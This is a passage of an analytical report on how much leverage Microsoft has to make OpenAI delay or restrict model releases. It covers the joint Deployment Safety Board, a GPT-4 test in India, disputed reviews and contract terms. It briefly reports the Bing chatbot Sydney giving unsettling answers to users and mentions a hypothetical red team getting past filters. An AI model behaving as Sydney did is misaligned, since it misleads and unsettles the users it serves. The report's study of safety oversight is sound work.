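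Microsoft's stake in OpenAI makes it harder to use the leverage it gets from scarce computing. A break that took 15% off OpenAI's value would cost Microsoft about $32 billion on that stake, roughly as much as a year of Azure sales to OpenAI. Cutting off half of OpenAI's computing would probably reduce its value by far more. OpenAI knows this, so a threat to cut it off completely isn't very believable. Microsoft could more plausibly refuse to supply extra chips, or charge more for them, because that would hurt OpenAI without lowering the value of Microsoft's stake much.

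### If demand falls or OpenAI can't pay

Microsoft is spending on the assumption that demand will last. As of June 2026, it had signed $329.1 billion of leases, mostly for data centres, that had not yet started. Some will run for up to 20 years. The customer contracts in its backlog last about 2.3 years on average, so Microsoft will have to keep finding customers long after those contracts end.

Hood argues that Microsoft could adjust if demand weakened. About two-thirds of its capital spending in the latest quarter went on chips and other short-lived equipment. It could buy less of that and delay construction. In January 2026 Microsoft told investors that customers had already contracted for most of the chips it was buying, often for the chips' whole useful life. These are good protections against a general slowdown, but the contracts help only if the customers can pay. Nadella evidently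 takes the risk seriously. In July he told investors that *1873* was "the book to be read". In that year, an American railway-building boom ended in a financial panic.

Suppose OpenAI owes Microsoft $40 billion for a year of computing but can pay only $25 billion. In a tight market, other customers might pay $36 billion for the same computers, so Microsoft would have good reason to take them back. In a weak market, other customers might pay only $15 billion. Microsoft would do better to accept OpenAI's $25 billion, and OpenAI would get a $15 billion discount because it was short of money. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI gives it another reason to be lenient, since forcing OpenAI into bankruptcy could make that stake worthless.

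This negotiation is more likely to happen in a weak market. OpenAI relies on investors to cover its losses, and they would probably lose confidence at about the same time as other customers cut their orders. Microsoft would then have the least power over OpenAI when OpenAI was in the most trouble.

Even then, Microsoft could hold out much longer. Losing $33 billion of Azure sales, with no savings on costs, would reduce its fiscal 2026 operating profit of $155 billion by about a fifth. OpenAI was losing more than $4 billion a month in the third quarter, even with all its computing available. In a long dispute, OpenAI would probably have to settle first, unless its other suppliers had enough spare computing to keep its products running.

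## What happened when safety checks and release plans conflicted?

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint body to review powerful models before release. It gave Microsoft a way to object to a release without threatening OpenAI's funding or computing power. Outsiders know the board mostly from reports that someone bypassed it or tried to, and the best-known report is about Microsoft.

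### How the board was meant to work

Microsoft described the board to the British government in October 2023, shortly before an international summit on AI safety. In *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, Microsoft (2023) explained that the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs a review. A threshold might cover any model that is much better at finding security flaws than those already on sale. (This example is invented, because the companies have not published the real thresholds.)

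Once a model crossed a threshold, staff from both companies documented for the board the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. Where appropriate, the evidence included outside evaluations and adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Microsoft wrote that the companies had used this process on several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then reviewed each product itself, because filters and other limits in a product can change how a model behaves.

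The thresholds applied before a model's first release and before "downstream deployment", which would include Microsoft putting an OpenAI model into Bing. The board was therefore a check on Microsoft as well as OpenAI.

Microsoft did not explain who sat on the board, how it reached decisions or what happened if the two companies disagreed. If each company had a veto, Microsoft could have stopped a release by voting no. If the board only advised, Microsoft would have needed other leverage to make OpenAI follow that advice. *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, a discussion on a forum for AI safety researchers, criticized the details as opaque, and they remain unclear.

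Even a conscientious board would have had trouble proving that a model was too dangerous to release. If nobody agrees on what counts as failing a safety test, the side that wants to release the model can always argue that it passed. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, testified in the Musk trial that there was no clear-cut way to test for safety. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, Toner said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

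### The test in India

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months adjusting it with human feedback before releasing it in March 2023. During that time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without telling them.

The fullest account is Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation of Altman, published in The New Yorker in April 2026. It draws on more than 100 interviews and, as Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) noted, on internal memos. According to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), a summary by the Indian outlet Madhyamam, Farrow and Marantz reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the DSB's clearance.

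The summary also reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the test, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it. Perhaps some OpenAI staff knew and objected, while the directors heard nothing. Tasha McCauley, a director, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

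Microsoft's public statements changed over time. In February 2023 a spokesperson said that Microsoft had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models", according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*. That may have been true of the first tests, but the statement didn't mention that later ones used GPT-4. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that, according to some staff, Microsoft had put an updated GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that Microsoft denied this. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had.

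The evidence that the test took place is strong, because Microsoft admitted it after first denying it. The claim that OpenAI advised against the test has weaker support, and may be a confused account of the warning OpenAI reportedly gave before Bing's chatbot launched worldwide.

Microsoft could run the test without pressuring OpenAI because it already had the model, the search engine and the computers. OpenAI could have protested, but it had no other cloud provider and was about to receive $10 billion from Microsoft. OpenAI doesn't appear to have punished Microsoft or even criticised it publicly, and the board's rules could hardly restrain Microsoft if breaking them had no consequences.

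### The warning about Bing's chatbot

Before Microsoft launched its new Bing chatbot, OpenAI warned it about "inaccurate or bizarre" responses if it used the early model, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*. Microsoft still opened the chatbot to a limited group of users in February 2023. The chatbot, internally named Sydney, told some of them that it wanted to be human and gave other unsettling answers.

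Microsoft also had complaints from its own users. Fortune (2023) reported that in November 2022 a user named Gupta wrote to Microsoft that Sydney "became rude" after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. The Microsoft representative who replied seemed not to know what Sydney was. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found earlier complaints that the chatbot behaved strangely after long conversations, a problem that became famous in February. These users may not have been talking to GPT-4, but they were describing the product Microsoft was about to launch.

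Microsoft told the British government that it had tested the chatbot extensively, with OpenAI's help on the model itself, and had released it in stages so that it could fix problems before more people had access. This is compatible with OpenAI's warning, since Microsoft could have tested thoroughly, heard OpenAI's concerns and decided the remaining problems were acceptable. In February 2023, Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi defended the company's approach, telling Axios, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab" (quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*). Within weeks of the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns.

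Microsoft may also have been in a hurry because of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched in November. A forum commenter attributed the early launch partly to resentment that OpenAI had upstaged Microsoft, but offered no evidence. Competition with Google would be enough to explain the hurry. Microsoft had a rare chance to take search users from Google, and every month of further testing gave Google time to respond.

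Other commenters suspected that Microsoft had received GPT-4 before OpenAI finished its own safety training and had then adjusted the model separately. They inferred this from the timing and from Sydney's tendency to repeat itself. Neither company has confirmed it. If they were right, OpenAI could spend months making ChatGPT safer and protect only its own customers, because Microsoft was selling a less carefully trained version of the same model.

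In this episode OpenAI wanted caution and Microsoft wanted a release, which reverses the roles people usually assume when they ask whether Microsoft can restrain OpenAI. OpenAI could only advise Microsoft, and its advice didn't change Microsoft's plans. There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI gave a warning, but poor evidence about details such as who gave it and whether OpenAI asked for a delay. Microsoft hasn't published the date of the DSB's GPT-4 review, so it isn't clear whether the board had approved the model by the time Bing's users got it.

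### Did GPT-4 Turbo need the board's approval?

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, on 6 November 2023, less than two weeks after Microsoft had described the DSB to the British government. People at OpenAI had disagreed about whether the model needed the DSB's approval.

In a video deposition that the court heard in May 2026, Mira Murati testified that, while she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman told her the company's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether Altman was telling the truth. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's were "not the same thing", according to *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies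 under oath* (Shopifreaks, 2026).

The same complaint appears in a 52-page memo that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote for its independent directors in 2023. One section was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever said that the screenshots in that section had all come from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about it, so the memo does not independently confirm the complaint. He also said he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. He had once thought he knew whether Altman opposed a review, but later realised his knowledge was only second-hand.

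So the accusation rests on Murati. She took part in both conversations and testified under oath, so she is a much better source than the memo. But she now runs a competing AI company, and a misunderstanding is possible, since lawyers often give qualified answers that a chief executive may repeat as a plain yes. Kwon's own account would help most. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the suit was about OpenAI's change into a profit-making company, so the verdict doesn't settle who was right about the review.

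If Murati's account is correct, Altman wanted to release the model without a review, and she wanted to be sure that it didn't need one. Microsoft ran the board jointly with OpenAI, but nothing in the published testimony shows it insisting on a review or asking why there hadn't been one. Perhaps it did so privately, or perhaps the board reviewed the model as usual. But Altman evidently thought, or at least said, that OpenAI's own lawyers could decide whether the joint board had to see a model. Microsoft would then have been able to review only the models that OpenAI chose to submit.

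### The threat that worked

Microsoft used much more leverage over OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman, but that dispute was about who ran the company, not a release. After Microsoft offered to hire Altman and the staff, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Bloomberg's reporting.

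Employees who threaten to resign usually have to find new jobs one by one, and many change their minds. Microsoft made it easier for OpenAI's employees to leave by offering them jobs together, under the same boss and with the computers they needed. The offer looked so firm that Fortune (2023) reported on 20 November that Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, now worked for Microsoft, though they never started there.

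The threat would also work only if the board cared whether OpenAI survived. Sutskever testified that OpenAI's executives told the directors the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would go against its mission. Toner answered that letting OpenAI be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. If all the directors had held to that view, Microsoft's offer might not have swayed them. Sutskever had wanted Altman dismissed, but he thought destroying the company at that point was definitely inconsistent with the mission. The board reinstated Altman five days after dismissing him. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring him back. She had reason to defend her part in the events, but her view matches what the executives told the board at the time.

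Microsoft used its leverage to keep the team together and return Altman to his job. No published account shows Microsoft asking for longer testing, a stronger DSB or any other safety measure in exchange. It helped reinstate a chief executive whom Sutskever had accused, in a memo, of lying about the DSB. Microsoft may well not have known about the accusation, because Sutskever had sent the memo only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email.

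Microsoft would find it hard to use the same threat to delay a model. OpenAI's staff were willing to leave because they wanted Altman back and feared for the company. They would have had much less reason to resign to help Microsoft get another month of testing, and unless they were willing to leave, an offer of jobs would have put no pressure on the board.

### The observer seat

After the crisis, OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on its new board, with access to meetings and confidential papers. This was a real improvement for Microsoft, which had received less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal.

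Microsoft gave up its nonvoting seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining the partnership. It wrote to OpenAI that the new board had made significant progress and that its own limited role was no longer necessary. OpenAI planned to hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors instead. The regulators' interest probably mattered more than Microsoft suggested in its letter, since even a nonvoting seat could make Microsoft appear to have influence.

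Microsoft probably lost little leverage over safety by giving up its observer seat on OpenAI's board. An observer hears what management tells the directors, and Altman had not told OpenAI's directors about the India test. The seat could have given Microsoft earlier notice of a risky plan, but Microsoft would still have needed the DSB or a commercial threat to stop it. There is no public record of Microsoft's observer objecting to a release.

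### Has Microsoft ever made OpenAI wait?

Nobody appears to have documented a case in which Microsoft made OpenAI delay or restrict a release for safety reasons. The DSB reviewed GPT-4, and OpenAI released the model about seven months after training ended, but OpenAI spent most of that time on its own adjustments. Microsoft put GPT-4 into Bing a month before OpenAI released it, which suggests that Microsoft was not pressing for a delay.

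The release of GPT-4o in May 2024 would have been a good opportunity for Microsoft to object. According to the Sun Journal, OpenAI's testers squeezed their safety evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. Many staff expected the model to pass but were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought. The reported objections came from OpenAI employees, not Microsoft.

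In July 2025, Microsoft delayed offering Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to Azure customers while it ran extensive safety checks, TechStory reported, citing people familiar with the matter. An earlier Grok chatbot had just praised Hitler on the social network X. TechStory contrasted this caution with Microsoft's usual practice of releasing OpenAI's models widely on Azure soon after launch.

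Microsoft lost very little by delaying Grok 4. Its products didn't run on Grok, it had no large stake in xAI, and offering the model straight after a scandal could have embarrassed it. Delaying an OpenAI model would have held up Microsoft's own Copilot features and reduced Azure sales. The Grok case shows that Microsoft was willing to delay a model over safety when it had little to lose. But its power was limited, because it decided only when its own customers got Grok 4, and xAI had already released the model elsewhere.

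Microsoft could easily have pressured OpenAI in private without leaving a trace. If it asked for three more weeks of tests on a model with no announced release date, nobody outside the companies would notice the delay. OpenAI might also fix a problem before submitting a model because it expected Microsoft to object, and then even the board's minutes would show no disagreement. People are also more likely to leak that a company skipped a safety review than that a review worked.

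Both companies also had reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft could not materially influence its policy, and an example of Microsoft delaying a model would have contradicted that. Microsoft was a defendant in the Musk trial and wanted to look uninvolved. Lopatto reported that its lawyers repeatedly asked witnesses to confirm that Microsoft had not been present at the events they described. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Microsoft had helped commercialise OpenAI, so they had little reason to look for times when it had slowed OpenAI down.

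The lack of a public case is decent evidence that Microsoft did not force delays often, but weak evidence that it never did. The strength of this evidence depends on how often a forced delay would become public. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in five would leak. If Microsoft had forced two delays, there would be a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) that outsiders had heard of neither. If it had forced 20, the chance that they had heard of none would be only about 1%.

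When Microsoft described the DSB to the British government, it was trying to show that its safety process worked. An example of the board delaying or changing a release would have been its most persuasive evidence. Microsoft described the thresholds, the documents and the review of GPT-4, but gave no such example. Confidentiality could explain the omission, although Microsoft could have mentioned a delay without naming the model.

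## What can Microsoft do today if it objects to an OpenAI release?

Microsoft can keep an OpenAI model out of its own products, but it has no clear published right to keep the model out of ChatGPT or off another company's cloud. Elsewhere, it has to persuade OpenAI or make the release more expensive.

The table shows where each option could have an effect. Models "on Azure" are those that Microsoft sells through Foundry.

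| Microsoft's option | ChatGPT | Models on Azure | Models on other clouds | Models used only inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object through the Deployment Safety Board | Possibly, if it still meets | Possibly | Possibly | Probably not |
| Reject the model in its own review | No | Yes | No | No |
| Share its red team's results with OpenAI | If OpenAI acts on them | Yes | If OpenAI acts on them | Only if OpenAI gives it access |
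| Apply its Frontier Governance Framework | No | Rarely | No | No |
| Refuse extra computing | Partly | Partly | Very little | Partly |
| Use its rights as a shareholder | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly |
| Criticize OpenAI in public | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Hardly |

### Does the joint safety board still meet?

The DSB is the only known body in which both companies review a model before its release, so an objection there could in principle have affected ChatGPT as well as Azure. A model that OpenAI used only for its own research probably wouldn't have triggered a review.

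There is no public sign that the board met in 2025 or 2026. The testimony about it in May 2026 concerned events in 2023. The April 2026 announcement by OpenAI and Microsoft covers clouds, licences and payments but not safety reviews. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) has a long chapter on developing and releasing AI, which describes an executive council, a red team and several kinds of review but no joint board.

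OpenAI's own rules don't give Microsoft a role either. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model's risks are acceptable. OpenAI may also consult outside experts, who could include Microsoft, but it doesn't have to follow their advice.

The board has probably lapsed or become less important. Microsoft presented it to the British government as an important part of its safety process, but left it out of a much longer description three years later. It may still meet, since neither company was obliged to mention it. Objecting there would do Microsoft little harm beyond some friction with OpenAI and a possible delay to its own products. But if the two companies couldn't agree, OpenAI could now sell the model on another cloud.

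### Microsoft's own review and tests

Microsoft reviewed every flagship model it added to the Azure OpenAI Service in 2024, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*. Its product teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases for expert advice that year, and Microsoft later reported nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026. Neither report gives the number of rejections, so it is hard to know how often a review stops a release.

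The best-documented example is Copilot Voice, which lets people talk to Microsoft's assistant. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which can generate speech. Before launching the feature in October 2024, Microsoft had internal and external testers attack both GPT-4o and the finished product. One risk was that the model might imitate a real person's voice, so the product team added a check that blocks speech too different from the voices users can choose from.

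OpenAI had released GPT-4o five months earlier, so these tests couldn't have delayed the model. They made Microsoft's product safer, and OpenAI could decide whether ChatGPT needed similar protection. The April 2026 terms don't appear to affect this kind of review. Microsoft can still reject a model or add restrictions, and the main downside is lost sales or a weaker Copilot.

Microsoft has a better chance of influencing ChatGPT when it tests a model early. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, published in August 2025, included results from Microsoft's AI Red Team, which had spent several weeks attacking successive versions of the model. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes this team as independent of product teams, so its testers aren't the people who need the model for a launch.

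Finding a problem at that stage is useful because OpenAI can still fix it easily, without withdrawing a product or publicly admitting a mistake. But the team judged GPT-5 favourably, so the case doesn't show how OpenAI would react to an unfavourable verdict. The published terms don't specify how early Microsoft gets a new model. If OpenAI handed it over a day before launch, Microsoft could do little more than decide whether to sell it.

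### A promise to pause that rarely covers OpenAI's models

Microsoft has promised to stop work on models that are too dangerous. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft screens its most advanced models for general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, that often come before dangerous ones. If a model does very well, Microsoft tests it for risks such as helping someone build biological weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks. It rates each risk low, medium, high or critical.

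Microsoft must add safeguards to any model rated high or critical and test it again. Senior executives then decide whether to approve the release. If Microsoft can't reduce the risk enough, it will pause development and deployment until it can.

This promise seems to cover an OpenAI model only if Microsoft has done a great deal of further training on it. The framework applies to another company's model when Microsoft fine-tunes it or trains it further using more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Adding filters or adapting the model to Excel would almost certainly take far less.

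The framework also covers any model subject to certain AI laws, including the European Union's AI Act. Read literally, that could include OpenAI's models. But Microsoft also describes the framework as governing "first party frontier model development", meaning models it develops itself.

The earlier version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), more broadly required screening for any model that Microsoft expected might have frontier capabilities, which could more easily have included a new GPT model on Azure. Microsoft says it narrowed the rule to match the scope of new regulations, and there is no sign that it had OpenAI in mind. Microsoft could still apply the same tests to a GPT model, but it hasn't publicly committed to doing so.

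### Withholding computing

Refusing to supply computing would affect more of OpenAI's work, because ChatGPT, the API and OpenAI's research all run partly on Azure. It is also Microsoft's only direct way to hinder a model that OpenAI keeps for internal use. Microsoft might learn of such a model through its access to OpenAI's research secrets, but the published terms give Microsoft no right to stop OpenAI from using it.

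In practice, Microsoft would be refusing to supply extra computing capacity. Suppose a new model needs 100 units of computing at launch. OpenAI frees 60 by retiring older models, gets 25 from other clouds and asks Microsoft for the last 15. If Microsoft refuses, OpenAI can still launch the model with tighter limits on each person's use. Fewer people would use it at first, but the model would be no safer.

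OpenAI would also decide where to make the cuts. It could keep the disputed model running at full speed and slow down a harmless image generator instead.

The main cost to Microsoft would be a fall in the value of its stake, of about $2.1 billion for every 1% that the dispute took off OpenAI's value. The April terms left this option in place, but it will weaken as OpenAI's other suppliers finish their data centres.

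### Shares without a board seat

Microsoft's stake of about 25% doesn't let it vote down a release. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the for-profit company and can replace them. Microsoft no longer has its observer seat, so it has to rely on OpenAI's meetings with its main partners.

The people who can stop a release are on the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, says the committee supposedly has an effective right to approve or halt releases. The group also says that OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions.

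That rule makes it easier for directors to delay a profitable model, but it limits what Microsoft can do with its shares. In theory, the directors should ignore a warning that a release would reduce the value of Microsoft's investment. They should consider evidence that the model could hurt people, no matter who presents it. In practice, they would probably pay more attention to Microsoft than to a small research group, because OpenAI still needs Microsoft's computers.

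Microsoft could also go to court. Delaware law lets shareholders who own at least 2% of a public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the company's public purpose. Microsoft owns enough shares, but it would probably lose if the directors had informed themselves properly and had no conflict of interest. A lawsuit would take much longer than a typical launch, so it would be a poor way to stop a release planned for next week, but Microsoft could use the threat of one to get documents or a meeting.

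### If Microsoft refused to host a model

Suppose OpenAI finishes a model that can help a moderately skilled attacker write complex malware. Microsoft would treat this as a high risk if it made a highly disruptive attack meaningfully easier. OpenAI puts technical help with known attack methods in the lowest of its three tiers. The companies could therefore disagree about how much protection the model needs even if they agree on what it can do.

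OpenAI adds filters and plans a launch. Microsoft's red team gets past the filters in 5 of 100 attempts and shares its results. OpenAI spends two weeks on improvements, which reduce the figure to 2 in 100, and decides the remaining risk is acceptable. Microsoft disagrees and declines to host the model.

Microsoft can immediately keep the model out of Copilot and Foundry. It might also try to stop OpenAI from running the model on the Azure computers that OpenAI rents for ChatGPT, but doing so could breach their contract. OpenAI might respond by running the new model on Amazon's computers and moving older models to Azure.

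Whether Microsoft could do more depends partly on the word "and" in the April announcement. Azure gets new products first unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support" what they need. SiliconANGLE (2026) keeps that wording, but eWeek's *Microsoft and OpenAI Rewrote Their Marriage Contract* and PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite the deal* use "or" instead, as does Foley's paraphrase.

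| Situation | If the contract means "and" | If the contract means "or" |
|---|---|---|
| Azure can run the model, but Microsoft refuses | The exception doesn't apply, so Microsoft could argue that OpenAI may not launch elsewhere first | OpenAI can launch on another cloud |
| Azure lacks something the model needs, and Microsoft decides not to add it | OpenAI can launch on another cloud | OpenAI can launch on another cloud |
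| Azure lacks something the model needs, but Microsoft wants to add it | OpenAI may have to wait | OpenAI can launch on another cloud |

The first row covers the hypothetical dispute. If the wording is "or", Microsoft's refusal would only move the model to another cloud, but if it is "and", the refusal might stop or at least delay the release.

The "and" could be a drafting mistake or deliberate. If it is deliberate, Microsoft would get a chance to add any feature that OpenAI needed and Azure lacked, and OpenAI could go elsewhere only if Microsoft declined. That would be a reasonable way to protect Azure's head start, and it would have nothing to do with safety.

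Even then, Microsoft would have trouble using the term to block a release. The same announcement lets OpenAI serve all its products on any cloud. Courts are also generally reluctant to let a company benefit from a condition that it has made impossible to meet, and OpenAI could argue that it had offered the model to Azure first and Microsoft had turned it down. To get an emergency order against the launch, Microsoft would normally have to show that it would suffer serious harm. That would be difficult if the harm was losing early sales of a model it had refused to sell.

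Under either reading, OpenAI would therefore most likely release the model without Microsoft, perhaps after a short delay. The technical work needn't take long, since GPT-5.4 reached Bedrock the day after exclusivity ended. OpenAI might wait longer if its lawyers were worried about the word "and".

Microsoft's refusal to host a model would have had more effect before April 2026, because until then OpenAI could sell API access to its models only through Azure. From 2025, OpenAI could use other clouds for ChatGPT, so a refusal would have affected it less. Before that, Azure ran nearly everything, and a refusal could have stopped a release altogether, though it might also have broken Microsoft's promise to host OpenAI's products.

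Today, refusing to offer the model on Azure would cost Microsoft money and do little to keep the model away from attackers, who could still get it through OpenAI or Amazon. Suppose Azure customers would have spent $100 million on the model in its first few months, and $70 million of that goes to OpenAI or Amazon instead. Microsoft would lose $100 million in sales. At the reported rate of 20%, it could also receive up to $14 million from the sales that moved, if OpenAI hadn't reached the cap, so it would be earning money from a release it considered unsafe.

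Refusing to sell the model could still influence OpenAI before the launch. Large companies would ask why Microsoft, which owns a quarter of OpenAI, wouldn't sell it, and some would delay buying it. OpenAI might agree to another month of work to avoid that. Microsoft would have the most influence if it objected privately, while OpenAI could still change its plans without embarrassment.

### Public criticism

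If private talks failed, Microsoft could publish its objections. This might affect a release through ChatGPT or other clouds, because customers, regulators and OpenAI's safety committee would hear about the problem. It would probably have little effect on a model used only inside OpenAI, since Microsoft may have to keep what it knows about such models confidential.

If Microsoft publicly warned about an OpenAI release, it would risk lowering the value of its stake in OpenAI and making OpenAI less willing to share models early. It would also have to explain why customers should trust the OpenAI models it was still selling. Some people might dismiss the warning because Microsoft sells competing models, so it would need to publish convincing test results without giving attackers instructions.

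The April terms don't mention public criticism. Microsoft has publicly stated product rules that differ from OpenAI's, but there is no well-known case of it urging customers or regulators to oppose an OpenAI release on safety grounds.

### Stricter rules for Microsoft's own products

Microsoft can keep a service out of its own products even when OpenAI plans to offer it, as it did with erotica in 2025. In October, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults who had verified their age, starting in December. Later that month, Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said Microsoft would not provide such a service, but other companies would.

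Suleyman was announcing a rule for Microsoft's products and did not claim that Microsoft could stop OpenAI. An adult who couldn't get erotica from Copilot could use ChatGPT instead. Because ChatGPT runs partly on Azure, Microsoft might even have supplied the computers for a service it refused to offer. OpenAI postponed the feature beyond December, saying it wanted better age checks, and there is no public evidence that Microsoft caused the delay.

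Microsoft can also restrict what its customers do with OpenAI's models. In 2025, Microsoft gave only approved customers full control over the safety filters in the Azure OpenAI Service. It has since introduced a policy on sensitive conversations, which it says requires measures to keep AI systems from acting too much like people and to help users avoid emotional entanglement. A company that builds a chatbot on Azure must follow Microsoft's limits, even if OpenAI would allow more.

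It was fairly easy for Microsoft to be strict about sexual content, because it sells mostly to businesses, and few of them want an office assistant that writes erotica. Restricting a model's programming or cybersecurity skills more than OpenAI does would cost Microsoft much more revenue, because its customers pay for those skills.

Microsoft warned investors in its 2026 10-K that it has limited ability to control or influence partners like OpenAI. Such warnings are partly legal protection, and Microsoft had reason to play down its influence while regulators were interested in the partnership. It had earlier accepted the CMA's view that it had material influence over OpenAI. The two positions are compatible because Microsoft can affect OpenAI's plans by supplying computing power, selling OpenAI's models and testing them early, but still be unable to stop OpenAI from releasing a model that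 Microsoft would refuse to sell.

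## Does hedging by both companies weaken or strengthen Microsoft's hand on safety?

Hedging has probably weakened Microsoft's leverage over demanding safety measures, such as a delay of several months, and may have slightly strengthened its leverage over measures that are easy for OpenAI to adopt. The effect depends on how much a measure would burden OpenAI, how much Microsoft cares about it, and what each company would lose if the partnership ended.

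### When would a threat to leave work?

If Microsoft demands a safety measure and threatens to leave without it, OpenAI should agree only if it would lose less from the measure than from a break. OpenAI can ignore the threat if Microsoft would lose more from a break than it would gain from the measure.

In the invented example that illustrated the Nash rule, each company would have lost 35 from a break at the start, but only 15 once both had hedged. Suppose Microsoft values an extra month of testing at 25 and threatens to break with OpenAI unless it gets one. At the start, OpenAI wouldn't believe the threat, because Microsoft would lose more from a break than the month is worth to it. Once both have hedged, the threat is believable, because Microsoft would lose only 15. But OpenAI would lose only 15 too, so it would agree to the extra month if it would lose 10 by doing so, but not if it would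 lose 20.

If Microsoft values a safety measure at 25, hedging can only help it, because its threat was useless before. Hedging hurts Microsoft when it values the measure so highly that OpenAI would have believed the threat even without hedging. If it values the measure at 40, Microsoft could have won anything that cost OpenAI less than 35 before both companies hedged, but only measures that cost less than 15 afterward.

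| Situation | Value of the measure to Microsoft | Microsoft's loss from a break | OpenAI's loss from a break | What Microsoft can win by threatening to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither hedges | 25 | 35 | 35 | Nothing |
| Both hedge | 25 | 15 | 15 | Measures costing OpenAI less than 15 |
| Only OpenAI hedges, and they renegotiate | 25 | 20 | 20 | Measures costing less than 20 |
| Only OpenAI hedges, and the old terms stay | 25 | 35 | 5 | Nothing |
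| Both hedge, but Microsoft still earns a lot from OpenAI | 25 | 30 | 15 | Nothing |
| Both hedge, and Microsoft cares little | 5 | 15 | 15 | Nothing |
| Neither hedges, and Microsoft cares a lot | 40 | 35 | 35 | Measures costing less than 35 |
| Both hedge, and Microsoft cares a lot | 40 | 15 | 15 | Measures costing less than 15 |

If only OpenAI hedges, Microsoft's leverage depends largely on whether the companies rewrite their contract. In a new negotiation, OpenAI would use its better alternatives to get a larger share. Microsoft would then have less to lose, which would make its threat more believable. Under the old terms, Microsoft would still lose 35 and OpenAI only 5, the worst position for Microsoft in the table.

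Microsoft's position today is probably closest to the row in which it still earns a lot from OpenAI. Microsoft has found other models for much of its work, but its sales of computing to OpenAI have grown. Corden called that concentration rather unhealthy for Microsoft's AI business. The concentration also makes it hard for Microsoft to threaten a complete break, however many other models it can use.

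If Microsoft values a measure at only 5, it can't credibly threaten to leave in any of these situations. But it could threaten something smaller, such as refusing extra chips before a launch. If refusing would cost Microsoft 3 and OpenAI 8, Microsoft might win a measure that cost OpenAI less than 8.

The example also leaves out that if OpenAI refuses and Microsoft leaves, Microsoft still doesn't get its month of testing. Leaving makes sense only if it spares Microsoft some harm or makes its later threats more believable. Suppose 10 of the 25 is the lawsuits and embarrassment Microsoft would avoid by no longer selling the model, and the other 15 is harm to the public that would happen anyway. Microsoft would then avoid 10 by leaving but lose 15, so OpenAI should expect it to stay. Microsoft's threats are therefore more believable when a model would embarrass Microsoft than when it would endanger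 people who aren't its customers.

Microsoft could also pay for a safety measure. If the extra month is worth 25 to Microsoft and costs OpenAI 20, Microsoft could take 22 off OpenAI's computing bill and both would gain, with or without hedging. The companies have repeatedly traded contract rights for money, but the published terms include no payment to OpenAI for longer testing or a later release. Perhaps they never discussed one, or Microsoft didn't value any such measure enough to pay for it.

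### The case that hedging weakened Microsoft

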